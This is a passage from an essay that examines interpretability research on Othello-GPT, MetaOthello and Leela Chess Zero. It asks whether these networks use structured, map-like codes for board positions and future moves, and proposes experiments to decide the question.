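| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Average fall, 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10%, 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
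| Fell below 1%, 48 squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Removing the neurons did more damage to the pattern the trees had linked them to than to other patterns, so the rules are more than convenient descriptions. The size of the difference depends on the measure. The average fall in the move's probability was about twice as large across all 60 squares, but near-total loss was ten times as common on the 48 outer squares. Even on those 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases.

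Singh and colleagues conclude from this incomplete effect that the network also predicts legal moves in ways their method misses. But the effect may be incomplete partly because of their filter. As they describe it, the filter excluded positions with the control pattern but kept positions where a third line of discs also made the move legal. In those positions, a network with a perfect rule list should still predict the move.

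They also replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high, but it fell sharply when they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation. The rules therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute, though more than half of the neurons in the layer were left out because a short tree didn't fit them well enough.

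### Where the rules fit badly

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, looked for similar rules in the part of the network that computes which discs flip, with less success. Maar started from a promising neuron in the second layer. Its weights suggest that it fires when a player who already has a disc on C2 moves to H7, G6 or F5, on the same diagonal, and flips every disc in between. The neuron covers three different moves, so it is more general than a single line in a rule list, but it is still tied to one end of one diagonal.

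Maar then defined a family of flipping rules. Each specifies the disc at the far end of the line, a direction, and the number of discs between the two ends, from one to six. Maar matched neurons to rules by comparing their activations across 10,000 games. To test the matches, a program identified which rules applied to a given move, left the matching neurons unchanged, and replaced the activation of every other neuron in the layer with its average. If the rules explained the flips, the matching neurons alone should have been enough to change the network's decoded board in the right places.

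In the earlier layers, Maar got no better results by keeping only the neurons that matched the rules than by replacing every neuron with its average. The results were better in the later layers, but so many neurons matched the rules there that a large part of each layer was still working normally. Maar considers this mild evidence against the view that single neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may have contained a bug.

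The two findings may not conflict. Maar's rules state exactly when discs flip, but the A4 neuron follows a rough rule that ignores colour. A network that adds up many rough rules would fail Maar's test, because no small group of neurons would get a flip right on its own. That network would still use separate rules for separate places, so Maar's negative result is not evidence for a spatial operation.

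Maar did find a mechanism that many squares seem to share. Othello-GPT's attention steps appear to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. In one example, the network's state had the wrong colour for D3 going into the second layer, and attention corrected it, apparently by drawing on a flip three moves earlier. Across 64,000 games, a simple model of this copying matched the real attention steps on the colour of 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square.

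So Othello-GPT is more than a list of rules for particular squares. But an operation that serves many squares is evidence of a map only if it also depends on spatial relations between them. Copying the colour of D3 from an earlier vector doesn't require any relation between the codes for D3 and E4, and the same kind of copying would work for sixty-four lamps in any order.

Maar noticed that different attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, do this copying for different regions of the board. The layout might help, because each head can carry only a small part of the information in a vector and may copy a group of squares more easily if their codes are similar. This is speculative, and the experiment didn't test whether the heads depend on that similarity.

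In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a smaller network that plays on a six-by-six board. Zhang replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with a substitute that has thousands of features, only a few of which are usually active at once, and fitted decision trees to those features. The trees predicted 58.1% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the sixth and last layer. Zhang suggests that the late layers check for outflanked discs in several directions at once, which is hard to break down into simple rules.

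That fall partly reflects a strict threshold, since "almost perfectly" means a score above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With a threshold of 0.90, trees predicted about 71% of the features in the last layer, although many of these trees were too complicated for a person to follow. The trees' inputs included about 700 facts about each position, some of them spatial, such as which squares were occupied along lines from the latest move, but this information didn't make the late features simple. The unexplained features could belong to a spatial operation, but they could equally belong to a complicated set of separate rules.

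Zhang also showed that some of these features affect the predicted moves. In one position, an opponent's disc made a particular move illegal. Removing nine features that tracked the disc raised that move's probability from 0.02% to 7.37%. Like the edits to Othello-GPT, this changed the apparent contents of a square but not the arrangement of the codes.

### Two readings of the same neuron

Singh and colleagues built a tool that finds the neurons for a given pattern. In one of their example patterns, C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" (they number the squares from 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a move to C0 is legal.

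On the detector reading, a neuron for this pattern simply adds up three signals. Let each of $e_{C0}$, $t_{D1}$ and $m_{E2}$ be 1 if the square has the right contents and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's activation could then be

$$a = \max(0,\; e_{C0} + t_{D1} + m_{E2} - 2),$$

which is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on how the codes for the three squares are related. The same neuron would work if the signals came from three corners of the board. The squares form a diagonal only because training gave the neuron large weights for those squares and not for others.

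On the structural reading, the neuron is part of a wider operation that uses the arrangement of the codes. For example, the same small step might lead from the code for C0 to the code for D1, and from D1's code to E2's. The network might use this step to check diagonals all over the board. Scrambling the codes would then disrupt the check, even if each square remained readable.

Both readings predict the same activation for every board, so fitting a decision tree can't show which is correct. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees fitted to one neuron at a time may miss relational patterns that appear only across several neurons. Finding a similar neuron for every diagonal wouldn't show which reading is correct either. The rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board, so rules the network learned separately would still look like copies of one another.

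The detector reading currently has better support. The neurons that researchers understand best are tied to particular squares, removing them impairs the network on the patterns they respond to, and the network has more than enough capacity for a long list of rules. None of these studies found a step that the later layers reuse across the whole board. But methods that examine one neuron at a time would probably miss such a step, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence than the rules they did find.

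### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the structural reading directly by gradually distorting the layout while keeping every square readable, and measuring how well the network still finds legal moves. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined a version of this experiment for the rat's map.

The square embeddings offer a way to do it. An ordinary edit with the factored probe keeps a square's embedding and changes the colour that goes with it. Here, researchers would keep the colours and change the embeddings. If $r_s$ is the old embedding for square $s$, $r'_s$ is the new one, and $f_{c(s)}$ is the embedding for whatever is on the square, the change in the binding matrix is

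$$\Delta B = \sum_{s} (r'_s - r_s)\, f_{c(s)}^{\top}.$$

As with ordinary edits, they would then find the smallest change to the activation vector that produces $\Delta B$.

The simplest way to get new embeddings is to rearrange the existing ones among the squares. Swapping a few would damage the layout slightly and shuffling all 64 would destroy it, but neither would change the vectors themselves. An experimenter could measure how well the layout corresponds to the board by the share of each square's closest embeddings that belong to its real neighbours. This share would fall to chance after a full shuffle. The probability that the network gives to legal moves would measure its success.

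At each stage, the researchers would have to train new probes to check that every square was still readable. Some squares might not be, because each embedding has only 52 numbers and there are 64 squares. The squares may be readable partly because those with similar embeddings tend to have related contents, and shuffling would remove that advantage. If the network did worse because it could no longer tell two squares apart, the result wouldn't be evidence about whether it uses the layout.

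The later layers would also need to adapt to the new codes, but not without limit. One solution is to retrain them only on moves whose lines of discs lie in the left half of the board, and then test them on the right half. As a control, researchers could rotate all the embeddings together, which changes the codes but preserves every angle among them. The two accounts of the later layers predict different results:

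| How the later layers find legal moves | After rotating the embeddings | After shuffling the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for each location | Only the left half recovers | Only the left half recovers |
| One operation that uses the layout | Both halves recover | Only the left half recovers |

If the network uses the same step across the whole board, relearning that step on the left should also repair the right, as long as the codes on both sides still follow the same layout. If the right half has separate rules, relearning on the left would not repair it. If the network uses the layout, partial shuffling should produce partial recovery on the right, with less recovery as the correspondence weakens.

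The results probably wouldn't be this clean. Codes for the two halves overlap, so some of the repair could spread even between separate rules. Researchers could measure this spread by first running the test on two small hand-built networks, one with a rule list and one with a step rule. If the test couldn't distinguish them, it wouldn't be worth running on Othello-GPT.

They would also have to change the codes everywhere the later layers could read them. Maar gave the last feed-forward step only the current move's vector from after the first layer and the output of the last attention step. The network's most probable move was then illegal just 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Most of what that step needs can therefore arrive through attention, which also reads the vectors for earlier moves. If those vectors kept the old codes, the network might find legal moves without using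 the new codes.

If the network recovered on the right only when the layout was intact, it would pass the checklist's fourth test, and the layout would help explain its legal moves. If rotating and shuffling had the same effect at every stage, the layout would resemble the one in V1 under the energy-saving hypothesis. It would be real, but the network would not use it to find legal moves.

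## Identifying what the structure corresponds to

A relabelling test could show that Othello-GPT depends on how its codes are arranged, but not what the arrangement corresponds to. The board determines the legal moves, which determine what appears in the game records, so a structure that matches one of the three will usually match the others to some extent.

### Which match explains success

Williams gives a deliberately silly example in which distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to mirror distances among asteroids in a far-off galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its activity patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies. Williams concludes that a correspondence counts only if it helps explain the system's success.

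Matches with asteroids are easy to rule out, but a match is harder to rule out when it is a by-product of another. Some language models have similar internal states for words that name similar colours. The models might be using facts about colours, or only facts about which words appear in similar sentences, which follow the same pattern as the colours.

Williams proposes adjusting the geometry of the network's activations to strengthen or weaken its match with each of the two candidates separately, then seeing which change affects success more. This works only where the candidates differ. For example, text probably pairs Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so a researcher could strengthen the match with word patterns while weakening the match with actual capitals.

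Chen and colleagues came close to this in a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses. They pushed language models' activations towards or away from those that fitted a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them towards helped only a little. Williams points out that they tested one correspondence without comparing it with a rival. They also scored the answers against real geography, although training had rewarded the models only for predicting text.

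### What success is for a network that predicts moves

That second complaint depends on a view Williams takes from Shea, that the history behind a behaviour determines what counts as success. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so the frog succeeds when it catches food and fails when it catches a speck of soot. For a network, the relevant history is its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. If human raters had then trained it further to give true answers, "Warsaw" would be a failure.

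Williams doesn't discuss board games, but the method carries over. In the random training games, a program picks each move with equal probability from the $n$ legal ones. If the network gives probability $q(m)$ to move $m$, its average loss in that position is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \ln q(m).$$

The loss is lowest, at $\ln n$, when every legal move gets probability $1/n$. In the example position White has six legal moves, so the minimum is 1.79. A network that put 10% of its probability on illegal moves and split the rest evenly among the legal ones would have a loss of 1.90. One that gave c5 1% and split the rest evenly among the other five legal moves would have a loss of 2.12.

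Success for this network therefore means finding all the legal moves and no others. Predicting the next token and finding the legal moves have the same standard of success here, unlike predicting the text and naming the capital. The order of earlier moves also doesn't affect the best prediction, as long as the board and the player to move are the same.

To minimize its loss on human games, a network must predict which legal moves players prefer, not just which moves are legal. Suppose strong players in the example position chose c5 90% of the time and d6 the other 10%. A network that gave each of the six legal moves equal probability would have a loss of 1.79, while one that matched the players' preferences would have a loss of 0.33. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that a chess network that learns only from the next move in good games has no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

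The order of moves can matter in human games too. If experts tend to reach a position by one route and beginners by another, a good model should predict different moves after each. So a researcher who weakens a correspondence in the human-game network should measure how well the network then predicts people's moves. Counting how many legal moves it still identifies would repeat Chen and colleagues' mistake. An illegal top prediction is still a failure in either network, since neither was trained on games with illegal moves.

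### The same moves under different rules

*MetaOthello* separates the board from the record of moves by keeping the moves the same and changing the board they produce. It uses a variant called NoMidFlip. If a move outflanks three discs in a row, ordinary Othello flips all three, but NoMidFlip flips only the two at the ends. The same list of moves then leads to two different boards, and often to different legal moves.

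The team trained a network on 20 million games of each kind without labelling them. Until someone plays a move that only one game allows, the record $s$ could come from either, so the best prediction is a mixture:

$$P(x \mid s) = P(g_1 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_1]}{|V_1|} + P(g_2 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_2]}{|V_2|}.$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sets of legal moves in the two games, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if move $x$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the games are equally likely, and the first allows ten moves and the second eight. A move that is legal in both should get 0.05 + 0.0625, or about 11%, while a move that is legal only in the first should get 5%.

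The network came close to this ideal, scoring 0.991 on ordinary Othello and 0.983 on NoMidFlip, where 1 is perfect. Its codes for a square were nearly the same in both games, except on squares where the two boards often differ. By the last layer, how often the boards differed on a square explained 95% of the variation in how far apart its two codes were. The feed-forward step in the fourth layer adds a signal that separates the two possible contents of a square. The signal averaged 2.16 on squares where the boards differed and about zero elsewhere.

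The team then pushed the components that carry this signal towards one game or the other. They measured the probability given to moves allowed only in ordinary Othello, as a share of the probability given to all moves that only one of the games allows. This share started at 48%, rose to 68% when they pushed towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip.

These results count against the idea that the codes correspond only to patterns in the record, since the codes differ where the boards do. They are less helpful in showing whether the codes correspond to the board or to the set of legal moves, because the discs that differ often make different moves legal. In another experiment, the team pushed the fifth layer towards NoMidFlip. The predicted moves shifted to suit that game, but the NoMidFlip board that probes could read hardly changed, even on the squares where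 the two games' boards differ. So the network can switch between two sets of moves without first rewriting the board that probes can read.

A second variant, DelFlank, shows the effect of training history. Players may place a disc next to any of their own, and outflanked discs disappear. The team expected only about 19 of 20 million DelFlank games to be legal in ordinary Othello too after ten moves. On records that stay legal in both games, probes for the ordinary board were about 99% accurate at layer five, but probes for the DelFlank board only about 67%. These records are compatible with either board, and the network mostly tracks the one that was useful during training. We should expect this if Williams is right that training determines which correspondence matters.

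### Different moves that reach the same position

The reverse experiment keeps the board the same and changes the moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why accuracy on the next move isn't enough to show that a network tracks a board. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until all are full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but its moves are legal more than 99% of the time.

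They tested the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones. They took pairs of openings that reach the same board, had each network generate 30 complete continuations from the first opening, and checked whether it would accept every move in those continuations when they followed the second opening. A move counted as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. The network failed on a pair if it rejected even one move.

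They also tested pairs of openings that lead to different boards. Recall is the share of continuations legal from only one of the two boards that the network correctly treats as legal from that board alone. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as legal from only one board that really are legal from that board alone. Finally, they let the network play whole games but randomly replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

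| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different boards, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Games fully legal, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Games fully legal, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The board is clearly a better guide to the random-game network's predictions than the order of moves. But this is evidence about the network's predictions, not its internal codes. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that always identified exactly the legal next moves would pass every test of this kind, however it worked inside. The network's high scores therefore add little to what its very low error rate already showed.

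The first test is harsh on the championship network, which scored zero. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves give it some 1,500 chances to fail. Even if its predictions for the two openings matched at 99.5% of those points, and the mismatches were independent, it would still fail on almost every pair. The 1% threshold also suits the random-game network, which gives most legal moves several per cent and illegal moves almost nothing. A network that predicts human choices will put many legal but unpopular moves close to 1%, where a small difference counts as a mismatch. Some of those differences may be correct predictions, because different openings may attract players who go on to choose different moves.

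The replaced moves are fairer evidence, because the network fails only if its own first choice is illegal. At a replacement rate of 1%, about 55% of sixty-move games would have no replacements. Since 66% of the games stayed legal, only about a quarter of those with a replacement can have stayed legal. This suggests that the championship network depends heavily on familiar sequences, and that patterns in the record explain more of its success than the board does. Cao and colleagues similarly suggest from these results that such a model has probably memorised statistics of familiar sequences.

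Chess networks trained on human games also do worse in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity tested a network trained on 16 million human games against an opponent that played random moves. The network made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 50% of games that began with 60 random moves. Their network trained on 10 million random games did even worse against random moves, so training on random games doesn't guarantee a better grasp of the position in chess.

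### Different positions with the same legal moves

The set of legal next moves is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the board, since finding that set is the random-game network's whole task. Many boards share the same set. Late in a game, for example, a disc may have no empty squares on its row, column or diagonals. No future move can then flip it or use it to outflank anything, so its colour will never affect a legal move again. More often, a disc's colour makes no difference to the legal moves now but will in a few moves.

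Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of the two a trained network generalises by. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, shared by every sequence reaching that board. They then trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences and checked how it labelled new ones, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and should show no consistent tendency to give two different boards the same label.

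To prevent the network from succeeding based only on which squares players had used, the researchers took 210 openings that played the same ten moves in different orders and ended on the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their twelve-layer transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training the network to predict moves had made it worse at distinguishing boards.

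They then calculated the second score separately for pairs of boards with different legal moves, where it was 0.625, and pairs with the same legal moves, where it was only 0.458. The four other kinds of network they tested showed the same pattern. When they trained networks with the Mamba architecture to output the board itself, the boards they got wrong often still had the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks are biased towards sets of legal moves, not boards.

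This is the best evidence for that rival explanation, but a network with an accurate code for every square could produce the same pattern of scores without grouping boards by legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than two boards with different legal moves, and such a network would tend to give similar boards the same label because their codes are similar. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would help to separate these explanations.

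Other results from the same study support the view that the structure corresponds to the board. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to say which colour had more discs, which the list of legal moves doesn't reveal. It was 95.6% accurate if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 75.4% accurate if it hadn't. When the question was which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the network useful information about the board beyond which moves were legal.

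Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how both sets of results can be true. They trained an Othello transformer on random games and compared probes for squares that affect the next legal moves with probes for squares that don't. The probes always did worse on the irrelevant squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but they still did better than chance.

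They then retrained the network from the same starting point and traced how three parts of the training signal contributed to each square's code. The first part, which comes from predicting the next move, had no clear effect for irrelevant squares (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74). The second part comes from later predictions that use the current activations (0.55 to 3.05). The third part comes from the network's use of the same weights at every move (2.93 to 9.91). Because the weights are shared, what they learn to compute about a square when it is relevant tends to be computed when it is irrelevant too.

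Training rewards the network for its predictions throughout the game, and a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal ten moves later. On Williams's account, this makes the board a better candidate for the target than any one set of legal moves, because it better explains the network's success over the whole game, although the network tracks some squares less accurately than others. If success meant only getting the next move right, tracking irrelevant discs would contribute nothing, and the set of legal moves would be the better candidate.

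### Rivals to the layout

These experiments all concern the contents of positions. None tests whether the layout of Othello-GPT's codes corresponds to the geometry of the board. The layout could instead correspond to the correlation between the contents of neighbouring squares.

Williams's method could separate these if the two patterns differ somewhere. They probably do, because a corner disc can never be flipped while discs near the centre change colour often. The squares a1 and b1 are as close together as d4 and e4, but their contents need not be equally related. Researchers could measure both patterns over many games, then shift the square embeddings so that they fit one pattern less well and the other no worse. If damaging the fit to the grid hurt legal-move prediction more than damaging the fit to the contents, that would favour the board's geometry. The opposite result would suggest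 that the layout corresponds to a statistical fact about Othello positions.

### Can a network that sees only move names represent a board?

A more general objection would rule out the board before any of these tests. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In their story, which Williams retells, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns which signals usually follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them, but it has no way to connect the islander's word for coconuts with coconuts. Othello-GPT seems to be in the same position, because its input is 60 arbitrary tokens and it has never encountered a board.

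Williams replies that a system could use a structure that matches the world as a step towards predicting text, even if training rewarded only the prediction. This reply is stronger for Othello than for coconuts. People often mention coconuts when there are none around, so their messages don't determine where the coconuts are, whereas a record of Othello moves, together with the rules, completely determines the position. In the random training games, the position also helped cause the next token, since the program could choose only from the moves that the position allowed.

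Scrambling the names in *MetaOthello* left the structure nearly unchanged apart from a rotation, so the names matter very little. Freeborn counts the convention linking each token to a square among the principles that connect the network's internal model to the game. People supplied that convention, but the network's inputs and outputs both follow it, which ties its code for f5 to moves on f5.

The objection is partly right, because nothing in Othello-GPT or its training makes its states about squares and discs in particular. Imagine a game in which control of 64 towns joined by straight roads changes hands by exactly the rules of Othello. Its records could be identical to Othello's, and so could the network trained on them. At most, then, Othello-GPT represents what the two games share: 64 places, the lines that connect them, and which side holds each one.

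## Testing for internal control, absent positions and error

The last two items on the checklist concern how Othello-GPT's codes behave, whichever game they are about. A map-like state should change by rules stored in the system, and ideally the system should also use such states for positions outside the current game. It should also be possible for the state to be wrong, and its errors should lead to bad results.

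### Where the flips come from

White's move to c5 in the example position flips the discs on d5 and e5, but the token for c5 does not encode either flip. The network has to supply the flips from regularities stored in its weights.

Cao and colleagues isolated this effect using moves that flip exactly one disc. They paired each move with another legal move in the same position that didn't flip that disc. For example, in one game White could play d7, which flips c6, or g1, which doesn't. The two records differ only in their last token, and neither token names c6. Over 1,000 such pairs, a factored probe's readings of the disc differed by an average of 13.98 logits (95% confidence interval 13.86 to 14.10). Logits measure log odds, so this difference is about a million-fold change in the odds.

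In this respect the network resembles the satellite-navigation device, which supplies the streets from its stored map. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also allow a detector to track something that never acts on it, because the two share a cause. Othello-GPT fits that description too, since each move determines both the new position and the next token. The network's state for f5 can therefore track the disc on f5 without the disc affecting it. The charge in Facchin's capacitor tracks the poisonous fumes in the same way, because both depend on how long the fire burned. On this view, the network's board code is an elaborate detector whose stimulus is the whole list of moves.

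The detector comparison fits the "empty" code, which a single token switches off whatever else is on the board. The navigation comparison fits the colour codes better, because a token's effect on the state for d5 depends on where the other discs are. Even if we describe that state as detecting the condition "the moves so far imply a white disc on d5", the condition already includes the rules of Othello, which the network has to get from its weights.

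It is misleading in another way, though. A navigation device keeps one estimate of its location and moves it along as the journey proceeds. A transformer builds a new activation vector for each move. Rofin and colleagues write this out in a formula that, in the notation used here, is

$$x_t^{l} = h^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \ldots, x_t^{l-1}),$$

where $x_t^{l}$ is the vector for move $t$ after layer $l$, and $h^{l}$ is the computation in that layer. A layer can read the vectors for earlier moves only as they stood one layer before. Suppose the network worked out each board by taking the previous board and applying the latest move. Every move would then use up a layer, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It must therefore combine evidence from many moves at once, even if some of its attention steps copy a disc's colour from an earlier vector and some of its neurons correct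 the copy.

So rules stored in the network do control how the colour codes change, but the network doesn't run a simulation that advances one move at a time. It comes closest to doing so when it plays by itself. Cao and colleagues picked an opening move at random and then let the network generate the other 58 moves by sampling from its own probabilities. Of 1,000 games produced this way, 885 were legal throughout. No outside game controlled the codes in these runs. Each game depended on the network's weights and on random draws, much as in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's imagined system without senses. But the network still received each of its own moves back as a token, and nobody has shown that its codes were ever about anything but the position those tokens had already produced.

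### Why following a game is a weak case of decoupling

Facchin takes two definitions of decoupling from Gładziejewski. A state is weakly decoupled from its target if no causal chain runs from the target to both the state and its consumer. It is strongly decoupled if the whole system has no causal contact with the target. Read literally, the strong definition is trivial for Othello-GPT to meet, because an abstract position can't cause anything. A pocket calculator's display is decoupled from the number 12 in the same sense, so passing this version of the test shows very little.

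A more demanding test is whether the network uses codes for positions that the record does not imply. In the example position, it might work out what the board would look like after d6, even though nobody has played it. A rat does something similar if its place cells trace a route before it sets off.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require the system itself to transform the vehicle, but in editing experiments the experimenter does it. Later layers respond sensibly to edited boards that differ from the real one, including boards that no game could reach. This shows that those layers could use a code for an absent position if something supplied one, but not that any part of the network ever supplies one.

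Computing future boards would also be of little use to the network trained on random games. White's six legal moves in the example are equally likely, so the record doesn't determine which board comes next, and working out all six boards wouldn't improve the prediction. It might help a network trained on human games more, because good players choose moves for their consequences.

Yuan and Søgaard tested Othello models on generating two moves ahead instead of one. GPT-2's error rate on random games was as low as 5.2% with enough training data. This test measures only output, and a model could produce legal moves two steps ahead without encoding a future board internally. To show that the model used such a board, an experimenter would have to find and edit it.

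Rofin and colleagues found that, during training, predictions later in the game help to shape the code for a disc that doesn't affect the next move. This effect, which they call "pre-caching", is easy to misread as evidence of anticipation. They illustrate it with a simple task in which a network reads a string of random tokens and must then produce the tokens that most often came after "A". The network has to record which tokens followed an "A" while it is still reading the random part, when doing so doesn't help it predict anything. Networks that received no training signal from later predictions couldn't learn the task.

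The note is useful later, but it is about something that has already happened. Similarly, a code for a currently irrelevant disc on an Othello board may help the network ten moves from now, but it is about where the disc is now. Decoupling requires a state about the later position.

### A square where no rook stands yet

Leela Chess Zero is a better place to look for such states. Its policy network is trained to give moves the same weight as a search program that examines many future positions, so it does better if it can predict what the search would find. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search to see whether it looks ahead within a single pass through its layers.

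Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether Leela uses information about the later rook move when it chooses the knight move.

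Leela has a separate activation vector for each square, so the researchers could disturb one square at a time. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the difference. Then they ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's vector with the same square's vector from the altered copy.

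Replacing the vector at the follow-up move's destination after layer 10, around the middle of the network, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the vector at the most important square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the destinations of the player's two moves, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

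They then looked for the route this information takes and found that one attention head often carries it from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's destination. When they set this one connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. When the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece made little difference. This is the best evidence of decoupling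 in the experiment, because the network seems to depend on what a rook would do from a square where no rook stands.

A probe trained to predict the follow-up move from Leela's activations predicted the correct destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

### Future moves or future boards?

These results show that Leela uses information about moves that have not been played, but not that it builds the position those moves would lead to. In the example, a full code for the future position would have a black pawn on g6 and no knight there. Jenner and colleagues probed for a move, not for the contents of squares two moves later. They also found no comparable effect for the destination of the opponent's reply, which is surprising if the network works through the moves in order. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles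 to matter.

The information could instead describe the current position. "A rook on h4 would give checkmate" is true before anybody moves, and a network could learn to recognise arrangements of pieces that make it true. Lin and colleagues found features of this general kind in a newer version of Leela. One feature in the second layer responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens to give checkmate on the next move. In a check by a program, 67% of the feature's activations fit this description, although the feature picked out only 10% of such squares. Because it appears so early, the feature looks more like a threat detector than the result of working through a line of play.

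Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines, testing the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third (counting both players' moves). The fifth move's destination affected the network's choice in most kinds of puzzle. A probe also found the seventh move's destination more often in the trained network than in an untrained one, though not reliably.

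The effects varied widely with the pattern of the moves. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. If all three moves go to different squares, no single head matters much. This suggests a set of special mechanisms rather than one general procedure for looking ahead. But the same head seems to respond to the same pattern at the start of a line and two or four moves later. A mechanism that works at several depths is more systematic than a list of separate responses, as Shea's account requires.

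Cruz also studied 609 positions where Leela gave two good moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of the follow-up to one move often made the other move more likely. So the network seems to carry information about more than one possible future and to weigh these against each other. Lin and colleagues similarly found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. But Cruz concludes that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

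A graded test like the one Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined for the rat would help. Researchers could train probes to read the contents of each square after the first two moves of a line, then edit that predicted board, for example by removing the pawn that would stand on g6. If Leela's choice changed as the edited board required, and larger distortions led to worse choices, Leela would be using a structure that stands for an absent position. The existing interventions disturb the vectors for future squares without controlling which future board they are supposed to represent.

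Even a clearly successful test would support a conclusion only about Leela. Its designers gave it the current board and a separate vector for every square, and trained it to match the results of a search. Othello-GPT has none of these advantages, and no experiment has shown it using a code for a position that the move record doesn't imply.

### A wrong code and a bad move

A board code can be wrong about a square without causing an illegal move, because some discs no longer affect which moves are legal. The later layers can also produce a bad move when the code is correct.

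Leela provides clear examples of the second case. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. It found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on the ones Leela solved. A probe could find the follow-up move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection still made the correct move less likely.

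The last layers overrode the solution, usually by replacing a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed the activations away from a preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So a bad move doesn't imply that the information behind it was bad. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case where Leela assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a checkmate in one move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced this partly to the network overweighting a defensive concern about a pawn on g2.

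Leela can't make an illegal move, because its output step removes them all. Othello-GPT can, and Cao and colleagues measured how often. They give an illegal-move probability that reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is a running total, not the risk at that one move. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move $i$, the total for a game up to move $t$ is

$$1 - \prod_{i \le t} (1 - p_i).$$

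A constant risk of about 0.13% per move would accumulate to 7.1% by the end of the game, so the rise doesn't by itself show that late positions are harder for the network.

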